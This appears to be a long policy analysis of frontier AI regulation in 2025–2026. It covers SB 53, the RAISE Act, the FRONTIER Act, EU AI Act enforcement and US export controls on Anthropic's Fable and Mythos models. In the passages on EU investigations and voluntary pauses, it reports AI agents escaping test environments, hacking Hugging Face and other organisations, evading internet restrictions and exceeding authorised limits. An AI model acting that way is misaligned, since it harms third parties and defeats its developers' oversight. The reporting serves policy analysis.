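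Trade associations still opposed SB 53. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had joined the EU code or had a safety agreement with the federal government. The final act makes a much narrower concession, letting the state accept incident reports made under equivalent federal rules. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. The final act also omits the audit requirement, but the public record doesn't show who wanted it removed.

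### How the RAISE Act shrank before signing

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Neither California law contained this rule in the same form. The maximum fine was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Technology companies and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, who had until the end of the year to sign. She proposed replacing most of the text with wording from SB 53. After negotiating with the bill's sponsors, she signed it in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it in the new year. The agreed changes removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fines by 90 percent. The sponsors kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, much shorter than California's usual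 15 days, and gained a new office to apply the law.

Hochul's changes weakened the act, as the industry wanted, but she could also defend them as bringing New York into line with California. They reduced the differences between state laws that companies complain about.

### Pressure on Colorado, Utah and Connecticut

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 concerned discrimination by AI systems used for decisions such as hiring and lending. It became a test of whether a state could keep an ambitious AI law that the industry disliked, although it wasn't a frontier safety law. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked for changes. In 2025, legislators delayed its effective date from February 2026 to June 2026.

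Then xAI and the US Justice Department challenged the law in court. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Colorado rewrote it before any court had ruled. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The suits made the old law harder to keep, but the governor's doubts and the earlier delay show that its future was already uncertain.

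In Utah the pressure came from the White House. HB 286, by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a state House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. The letter is strong evidence of federal influence, but it doesn't show that any developer asked for it. Sponsoring the bill didn't prevent Fiefia from defeating a sitting state senator in the June Republican primary, by 69.5 percent to 30.5.

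An industry request can also fail completely. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which lobbies for companies including Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, opposed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI bill, at a hearing in March 2026. In May, CCIA asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, warning of fragmented regulation (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Lamont still signed the bill.

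### The ban that lost by 99 to 1

Fighting each state separately is expensive and uncertain, so companies and their allies asked Congress to override state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, a briefing for opponents on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, warned that the moratorium would replace state and local laws "with nothing". It also argued that the wording could stop people from suing over a death or a wrongly denied insurance claim if an AI system was involved.

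A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but its provisions must concern taxes or spending. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, described how this rule changed the text. Senator Ted Cruz first offered a version much like the House's, but without its exemption for criminal laws. After the Senate parliamentarian, who interprets the chamber's rules, raised concerns, Cruz tied enforcement more closely to federal broadband money. The think tank argued that states with AI laws could lose access to much more than the $500 million the bill added, probably the whole $42.5 billion programme.

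Child safety groups and state officials of both parties objected to the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians, negotiated a shorter version with more exceptions but then abandoned the compromise. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters also voted to remove it once they knew they had lost.

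Supporters tried again that autumn with the yearly defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. President Trump, Cruz and the US Chamber of Commerce backed the effort, according to S&P Global (2025). Republicans were again among the strongest opponents. Florida governor Ron DeSantis called the provision "a subsidy to Big Tech", CFO Dive reports. It was left out of the final bill. Both defeats are consistent with the advantage of the status quo, which now protected the state laws that companies wanted to override.

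### What a president can do without Congress

On 11 December 2025, Trump issued Executive Order 14365 to try to do part of what the Senate had refused to pass into law. He told the Justice Department to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the broadband money.

An executive order can't repeal a state law, as Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, pointed out within days. The order relied instead on lawsuits and the threat of lost funding, which could still influence states that didn't want a court case or couldn't spare the money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal law already overrides laws such as Colorado's where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission had no power to preempt state law.

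Outside groups kept pressing Congress for a statute. In January 2026, *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), from a coalition led by Americans for Prosperity, asked for a temporary override of certain state laws while Congress wrote a national one. The White House set out its own framework on 20 March. According to the National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026), the framework would let states keep their general laws on fraud and child protection, their zoning rules and control over their own use of AI. But it would bar them from regulating AI development or penalising developers when someone else used a model unlawfully.

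Republicans disagreed about the details. Two days earlier, Blackburn had published a draft that would also have overridden state rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models, but would have let private citizens and state attorneys general sue developers for harm caused by defective AI systems. A large developer could have been worse off under that draft than under the state laws it would have replaced.

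### The FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) noted that this could override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

Most of the first reactions were hostile. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes the AFL-CIO, America's largest federation of trade unions, as refusing to accept any limit on states' efforts to protect workers. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the override "a generational mistake". Carson co-founded Public First, whose largest known donor is Anthropic. Anthropic's own draft bill would override some state laws, so he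 was evidently not just repeating his donor's position. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the freeze.

The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the safety provisions and introduced them on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The table compares the draft, as described in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), with the bill, as summarized in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

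| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| State laws it would override | Laws on how companies build AI models, for three years | New duties on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
| Who must publish a safety plan and pay for audits | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years |
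| Compliance audits | Every six months | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation per day | The same, but $10 million for breaking an emergency order |

The new threshold would cover a young company that had raised and spent $2 billion on AI but earned only $60 million. The draft would have exempted that company from the main duties. The bill made audits less frequent but added a stricter check on "very large" developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending.

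The bill would require a very large developer to hire an independent verification organisation to assess it continuously. The verifier would judge whether, with the company's precautions in place, a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This goes further than checking whether the company followed its own plan, a test a developer could pass by promising little. But the developer would choose its verifier from those the government had licensed, much as factories chose their auditors in Gujarat. Congress's audit office would report every year on whether the verifiers were independent.

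Frontier developers of every size would have to publish a report with each new or substantially changed model and notify a new official in the Department of Commerce of critical safety incidents. State attorneys general could request the incident reports and audit results, and could help enforce the rules. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

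The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last at most 45 days and a final one 90 days, though the Secretary could renew it after a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing and go to court. Anthropic's draft would instead require the department to persuade a judge first. The $10 million daily fine would also deter developers from defying an order. The model in the earlier example of a withdrawal order earned about €8.2 million a day, so keeping it on sale would lose money.

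The sponsors have said that advocacy changed their bill. In *What They're Saying*, Rep. Lori Trahan's office credited the feedback it had received with narrowing the override. In another release, the office reported that the consumer group Public Knowledge now backed the bill because the change had answered its central concern. This evidence is as strong as the evidence about Anthropic and SB 1047, but most of the known pressure here came from groups that wanted to protect state law.

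Fathom and AVERI, which both praised the bill, had an interest in it because they promote outside checks on AI developers and the bill would make such checks compulsory. AVERI still wanted assurance that state laws would remain in force until their federal replacements were ready. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the bill's remaining override of state laws and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

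Events mattered too. When the bill was introduced, Erin Houchin, one of its Republican sponsors, cited an AI system that had just broken out of its developer's test environment. Incidents like this can win votes for audits and incident reports even without lobbying.

### From a ceiling to a floor

The July bill would have set a federal ceiling on new state duties in three areas. New York, for instance, could not have introduced its own audits if it thought the federal ones too weak. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would set a floor instead, overriding only state laws weaker than the federal rules.

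A federal floor is hard to apply when a state's law is stricter in some ways and weaker in others. Suppose a state requires incident reports within 24 hours but audits only every two years, while the federal law allows 15 days but requires yearly audits. A court could compare each rule separately and keep the stricter of the two, or it could judge the state's law as a whole. Developers would want to know which approach applied before deciding whether a floor was better for them than the existing state laws.

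Lobbying probably does not explain the timing of Trahan's change. She made it 16 days after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and a legislator whose party is about to take control needs to concede less to the other side. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a *Politico* report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

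*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. At the end of November, the full text of Trahan's rewrite was still unpublished. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January expires and has to be reintroduced. In the new Senate, Democrats will have 56 seats, four short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto whatever passes. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that, at a debate on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive AI law within a year. Matt Schruers, head of CCIA, expected some progress but doubted that a law would be comprehensive.

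### The 600-billion-dollar case against a patchwork

The industry argues for a single national law because companies sell the same AI products in every state. If each state defines an AI system differently or requires its own paperwork, a company has to build several versions of a product, follow the strictest rule everywhere or leave some states. Schruers gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but also restrict the personal data they would need to do it. He said small businesses would suffer most. Crenshaw, of the US Chamber of Commerce, reports that 65 percent of small businesses worry about the cost of conflicting state and local AI laws, and that a single California rule on algorithms could cost businesses over half a billion dollars.

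The largest figure in the debate comes from CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025). Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion from 2026 to 2035.

The smaller part, $39 billion, would come from cheaper contracts. The government spends about $1.3 trillion per decade on professional services such as consulting. Wagener assumed that AI makes workers 15 percent more productive and that uniform rules would raise its use by 20 percent. Multiplying the two gives a 3 percent saving on that spending. The 20 percent is an assumption, not a measurement of how state laws affect AI use.

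The other $561 billion would be extra tax revenue. Wagener started with an estimate by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will make the American economy 1.5 percent larger by 2035. He added up the extra output for each year and assumed that the government would collect 17.3 percent of it in tax.

The Penn Wharton figure is an estimate of AI's effect on the economy, not the effect of preemption. CCIA compared an economy that gets the whole benefit of AI with one that gets none of it, and attributed the difference to preemption. If state laws would reduce the benefit by a tenth rather than eliminate it, overriding them would raise about $56 billion in extra tax revenue. The calculation also leaves out any harm that state laws might prevent.

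Six months earlier, Wagener had produced a much lower figure. CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) put the benefit at up to $269 billion. It assumed that AI would add more to annual growth than the later estimate did, but it counted the same yearly gain ten times instead of compounding it. Because the estimate more than doubled when the method changed, it is a poor guide to the cost of state laws, though it does show that any real effect on growth would be expensive.

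The figure is even less useful for judging the FRONTIER Act. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, but that count covers every kind of AI law, including many on deepfakes, chatbots or the use of AI in health care and insurance. The FRONTIER Act would leave most of them alone, since even the July version concerned only catastrophic risk from frontier models. Only three states have frontier laws of that kind, and California and New York use the same compute and revenue thresholds. The companies those laws affect can also afford lawyers.

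States mainly reply that Congress has offered nothing better. The New York State Senate's *Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off at the Knees* argues that the choice is between state laws and almost no lasting federal law. Fiefia added that states can try different rules and give Congress examples to build on. He would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which some opponents of preemption would not accept. But he objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Butler suggested that Congress match the strongest state protections. If it did, allowing states to set stricter rules would make little difference at first, but states would need that power to respond to new dangers.

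The industry's case is therefore strongest for everyday products that have to work in 50 states and weakest for frontier safety laws, because a developer can send the same safety plan to California and New York with minor changes. That could change if many more states passed frontier laws with different audit standards. The frontier bill that Fiefia plans to reintroduce in Utah could be an early example.

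### When developers disagree

Anthropic's support for SB 53 made it harder for others to claim that no frontier developer could accept the law. But SB 53 was also milder than SB 1047, so its success doesn't show how much the endorsement mattered. Anthropic had given SB 1047 qualified support, but Newsom vetoed it. The two cases suggest that one developer's support can help a modest bill, but isn't enough to get a demanding one signed when Google, Meta and OpenAI oppose it.

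OpenAI's position has moved further than Anthropic's. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and asked for a way around SB 53 in 2025, but welcomed the amended RAISE Act at the end of that year. By June 2026, according to Semafor, it was promoting "reverse federalism", in which Congress would build on state laws, including a relatively strong one in Illinois that Anthropic also supported. An unnamed person familiar with the industry's thinking told Semafor that companies were growing impatient because states were getting ahead of Congress. Once OpenAI had to obey several state laws anyway, a national version would add little to its obligations and could protect it from stricter laws later.

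State laws had therefore changed what at least one developer lobbied for. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, said in September that both large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and third-party audits. The leading companies already follow these rules in part. The RAISE Act's ban on releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk would have restricted OpenAI's and Anthropic's main business, and neither company had tried to revive it.

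Agreement on audits also doesn't settle whether states may set stricter rules. Anthropic's draft would stop states from adding their own rules in some of the same areas as the July bill. CCIA was not among the groups that Trahan's office quoted in support of even the July bill. Developers that want a national law mainly to prevent stricter state rules have much less to gain from one that only sets a minimum, so some that supported the audits in July may oppose the same audits in Trahan's new version.

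## What governments have so far made AI developers do

The frontier AI laws that survived this lobbying mostly make developers write safety plans, follow them and report when something goes wrong. None requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to shut down two of its models worldwide, but it relied on export control law, which Congress had written for other purposes.

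### The rules in December 2026

The table covers the three main laws that set duties for frontier developers. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the main safety duties | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Same as California |
| Main duties | Test models, reduce severe risks, protect models from theft | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each model | Same as California |
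| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Enforced by | The European Commission's AI Office | Attorney General | Department of Financial Services and Attorney General |

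In the EU, every company that offers a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* adds duties for developers of the most capable models. They must look for dangers by attacking the model as an adversary would, and assess and reduce risks to the EU as a whole, including risks that arise during development.

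According to Tech Policy Press, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the EU's code of practice, while Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta signed none of it, so it has to convince the Commission that it meets the same duties in another way.

The European Commission can fine a developer for breaking the rules, ignoring a request for information, giving a misleading answer or refusing access to a model, according to its *Article 101* page. It therefore doesn't have to prove that a model is dangerous before fining a developer for refusing to let officials examine it. The developer can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

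The European maximum for a developer with a yearly turnover of €20 billion is €600 million, about 200 times New York's highest penalty for a single violation. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, but a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could be fined 30% of it.

The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a developer that ignores the request risks another fine. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, it may negotiate first and make the developer's promises legally binding. The act requires a "serious and substantiated concern" before the Commission can ask for new safeguards to reduce a systemic risk, but a withdrawal only has to be "necessary and appropriate". A developer facing the loss of its main product would almost certainly ask a court to interpret that phrase.

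California tells developers which subjects to cover in their frameworks but leaves most of the content to them. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists ten subjects, including computer security, outside assessments and the danger that a model used inside the company will get around its controls. A developer must describe its approach to outside assessments, for example, but the law doesn't say how many are enough. The developer may weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

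SB 53 also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether they follow their frameworks. A developer can defend itself by showing that its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. This ban could matter more than the duty to have a plan, because it lets the state compare a company's public statements with its internal records.

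New York requires the same frameworks and model reports as California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The two states differ mainly in who can change the rules later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the New York department's rule-making power as broad. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the law's definitions, and the legislature must pass them. New York can therefore respond faster to a new danger, but companies have more reason to lobby the department after the law takes effect.

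Illinois's SB 315 goes further than either law by requiring audits from 2028. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 set standards for AI auditors but don't require developers to hire one. The Illinois requirement could bring those auditors their first regular customers, since the same few developers operate in both states.

### What Europe has done with its powers

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. In July, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), more than 700 agents took part. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*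 (2026) reports that a testing partner had mistakenly left Claude connected to the real internet, and that Claude exploited simple weaknesses such as poor passwords.

The Commission sent its first formal questions to developers in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of recipients. Developers of some of the most advanced models had to explain their security, their use of outside testers and how they monitor models after release. The Commission also questioned more than 30 other companies because they had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

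OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily given the Commission documents about the hacks. In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported, citing Euronews, that the AI Office had found those documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The office sent both companies more questions in early November. The Commission received their replies on 24 November and was still studying them in December.

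Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expected formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January. The European Commission had not fined either company and would confirm only that it had asked for information.

Four months without a decision is not unusual for a European investigation, and the Commission does punish large technology companies. In July it fined Google €890 million under a different law, on competition in digital markets. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that Google changed its search results that September to stop favouring its own services. A developer would be unwise to assume that the Commission won't use its new powers. But President Trump accuses the EU of targeting American companies, so a heavy fine against OpenAI or Anthropic could start a dispute with the US government.

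Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, admitted in November that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. She said the companies had filed reports, but officials still lacked an overall picture, partly because developers sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. A reporting deadline is of little use until somebody at the company notices the incident. The Commission has also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

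### Do the laws cover accidents during testing?

The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic may depend on whether the AI Act applies to models that are still being tested. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. According to Constantin, lawyers argue that the Commission therefore has no authority over the summer's tests.

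The Commission's best reply is Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce risks that may come from "the development" of their models. This requirement would do little if it applied only after development had finished. Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission could treat the hacks as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The lawyers' argument is also weaker where a developer was testing a model it already sold.

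California's law does cover internal use, but it has a different gap, because most of its definition of a critical safety incident depends on severe harm. An escape counts if it kills or injures someone, or if a catastrophic risk comes about, which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The hacking of Hugging Face caused neither kind of harm.

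The only other category that might apply covers models that deceive their developers. A developer could argue that an agent which broke out while trying to complete a test hadn't deceived anyone. The same event could then lead to a European investigation, yet not have to be reported in California, where both companies have their headquarters.

California's first public report on incidents is due on 1 January 2027. It will give only anonymised totals, and the individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. If the total is low, readers won't be able to tell whether few dangerous events occurred or companies decided that most of them didn't meet the definition of an incident.

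### How good the companies' frameworks are

In 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French research organisation, scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would still have scored only 52 percent. Almost none of the companies set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or said how capable a model would have to be before they paused development.

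Those criteria are stricter than any American law, so a low score doesn't mean a company broke one. But a state that makes companies follow their own frameworks can enforce only what those frameworks contain, and the study suggests that in 2025 the frameworks left out a lot.

A dispute in February 2026 showed how hard it can be to enforce even developers' own safety frameworks. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model acting against its developer's wishes. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and conceded that its wording was ambiguous, according to *Fortune*.

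If a company writes its own rule unclearly, it can later choose the less demanding reading. A regulator could prevent this by asking for clearer wording when the company first publishes its framework. New York's new office will be able to do that if the department's rules require it, but a state that waits for a violation will have to argue about the wording in court.

The European system has a similar weakness. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which several research groups, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check what developers declare, including how much computing power they use and what their tests find.

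### How the US restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The American government was much faster than the European Commission, but it had no law designed for the purpose. In early May 2026, after Anthropic had shown its Mythos model to selected users, officials discussed making developers get clearance before releasing some frontier models. The National Law Review reported that Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared the idea to the FDA's review of drugs. But President Trump's executive order of 2 June created only a voluntary process.

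Ten days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its Fable or Mythos models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement applied worldwide, even to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. An American company had reportedly told senior officials that researchers could get around the safeguards and use the models' full hacking abilities, including finding unknown flaws in software and writing code to exploit them.

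Anthropic said it couldn't quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it disabled both models for everybody the same day. The rest of the case took less than three weeks:

- On 26 June a second letter exempted some "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed unavailable.
- On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models.
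- On 1 July Anthropic made Fable 5 available again worldwide.

The export controls seem to have made Anthropic do more about safety. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the government lifted them after the company had added safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a post on X in which Lutnick said his department had evaluated "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. Companies in other industries have also moved quickly once officials kept a product off the market. But neither Anthropic nor the government published enough evidence to show how much safer the models had become.

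Anthropic maintained that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too. If so, restricting one company's models did little to protect anyone, because an attacker could use a rival's. If not, the government probably prevented some attacks. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) points out that the department published neither the order nor its reasons at the time, so outsiders couldn't judge whether Anthropic was right.

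### Whether export law allowed it

The Commerce Department relied on two powers. One lets it place temporary controls on new technologies essential to national security. The other lets it privately require a company to get a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. Officials had often sent private letters of this kind to chipmakers, usually about particular buyers in China.

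Mayer Brown found several weaknesses in applying these powers to Fable and Mythos. The department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. Its second power concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner, including Canadians and the British.

The letter also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that remote access to software was not an export if the customer received no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to bring some remote access under export control, which suggests many legislators thought the department didn't already have that power.

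An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority. The government withdrew the controls 18 days after imposing them, which removed the customer's immediate problem. A court may therefore never decide whether the order was legal, and officials could impose similar controls again.

Even if the order was legal, export law is a poor way to regulate safety, because it controls who may receive a product and has little to do with how dangerous the product is. The order as written would have let an American criminal use Fable 5 without a licence. The public was protected from that only because Anthropic couldn't separate its American users from the rest, and so couldn't carry out the order as written.

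In February the Department of War had named Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Just Security reports speculation that officials were targeting the company. Nobody has proved this, but it is hard to rule out because the order is secret and the government has published no standard for it. Other developers also have little idea what they must do to avoid the same treatment.

In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a legal process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Anthropic's own draft bill would require the department to persuade a judge before blocking a release. That might have taken longer than a day, but the department would have had to show the judge its evidence.

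### The request about GPT-5.6

On the day of the second letter, another developer announced that it was releasing its new models only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. The German broadcaster DW identifies the developer as OpenAI and the model as GPT-5.6. OpenAI had shown the government what the models could do before the launch and told it who the partners were. It called the limited release a "short-term step" and expected to offer the models more widely within weeks.

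This was a request, so OpenAI could in theory have refused. But the government had just taken a competitor's best models off the market. Any company that wanted to avoid a similar letter would have been sensible to agree to a short delay, even if its managers thought the request unnecessary.

A quiet request has some advantages over a formal order. Officials don't need to prove anything in court, and the company can negotiate over details that only its engineers understand. But neither the public nor Congress can easily find out what the two sides agreed to. A company with good connections might also receive a gentler request than one that officials dislike.

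### What developers do without being forced

Government testing before release is the best-established voluntary measure. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation agrees with developers to test their models for dangers such as cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. The UK's AI Security Institute does similar work. Neither body can stop a release, and developers get free advice from skilled testers, so participation is weak evidence of how much money a company would give up for safety.

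On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. News reports described the accord as legally unenforceable. It has an advantage over a single company's promise because it applies to most of the leading American developers. But a company can still save money by spending less than it promised, and no authority can fine it for doing so.

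Anthropic's policy shows that competition can make even a careful company unwilling to take safety precautions alone. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it removed that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. This fits the racing model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader with a close rival takes fewer precautions. The change doesn't show that Anthropic cares little about safety, since it could reasonably think that pausing alone might only let a less careful rival take the lead and make everyone less safe.

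Later that year developers paused some of their work. In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until the 28th. Anthropic reported that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and stopped its riskier kinds of training for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused more of its training after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters.

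These pauses are good evidence that developers will sometimes accept a large cost without being ordered to. A two-week delay would cost the invented developer in the earlier examples, whose model earns €3 billion a year, about €115 million. That is more than five times the $20 million round of testing that another invented developer had good reason to skip.

They are weaker evidence that companies would spend enough if governments left them alone. The pauses came after agents had hacked other companies, when developers also had to fear lawsuits, angry customers and new laws. A developer whose agents keep escaping also has a commercial reason to fix the problem, since few businesses would let such an agent into their own systems. A company's willingness to stop when it finds a serious danger that customers don't care about and outsiders don't yet know about would be the test, but that is inherently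 hard to observe.

Each company also decided for itself when it was safe to continue. A regulator could have demanded proof before training resumed, and a rival under the same rule could have stopped at the same time. The Commission's experience supports the case for legal powers. It got some documents from OpenAI and Anthropic by asking, but needed those powers to demand the rest.

### Whether regulators can keep up

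The European Commission planned for about 140 staff when it set up the AI Office in 2024. Some of them promote European AI or work on rules for ordinary products, so only part of the office supervises frontier models. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes outside help from a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford. Employees of AI companies can report violations through a secure channel.

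The Commission still needs somewhere to test the models. In September it was building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the EU had waited months for access to Mythos. The Commission can now fine a developer that refuses access, but its officials also need to be able to run the model safely and know what to look for.

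National institutes have more experience but less authority. The UK's institute had a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025, enough for a substantial technical team. Congress provided up to $10 million for its American counterpart in 2024. Anthropic contributed four times that maximum, $40 million, to Public First before the 2026 elections.

The pay gap is even harder to close. The British institute has advertised research jobs at up to £145,000 (roughly $190,000), which is generous for a government post. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee, almost eight times as much even without salaries. Some experts will accept lower pay because they think the work is important, but a regulator that depends on them can lose years of experience when two or three leave.

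A regulator needs fewer staff when the law requires more evidence from companies. The FDA, for example, doesn't have to match companies' workforces because it can wait for them to prove their case. The American frontier AI laws mostly require the state to find a violation and prove it instead. The EU is in between. Developers that don't follow its code of practice have to show that they comply with the law, but the Commission has to justify removing a model from the market.

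Money and skill won't help if officials apply the rules inconsistently. The Commerce Department, which would receive the emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act, also licenses exports of AI chips. Lau and colleagues describe records showing that by May 2026 the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then. A month later, the department barred all foreigners worldwide from using Fable 5.

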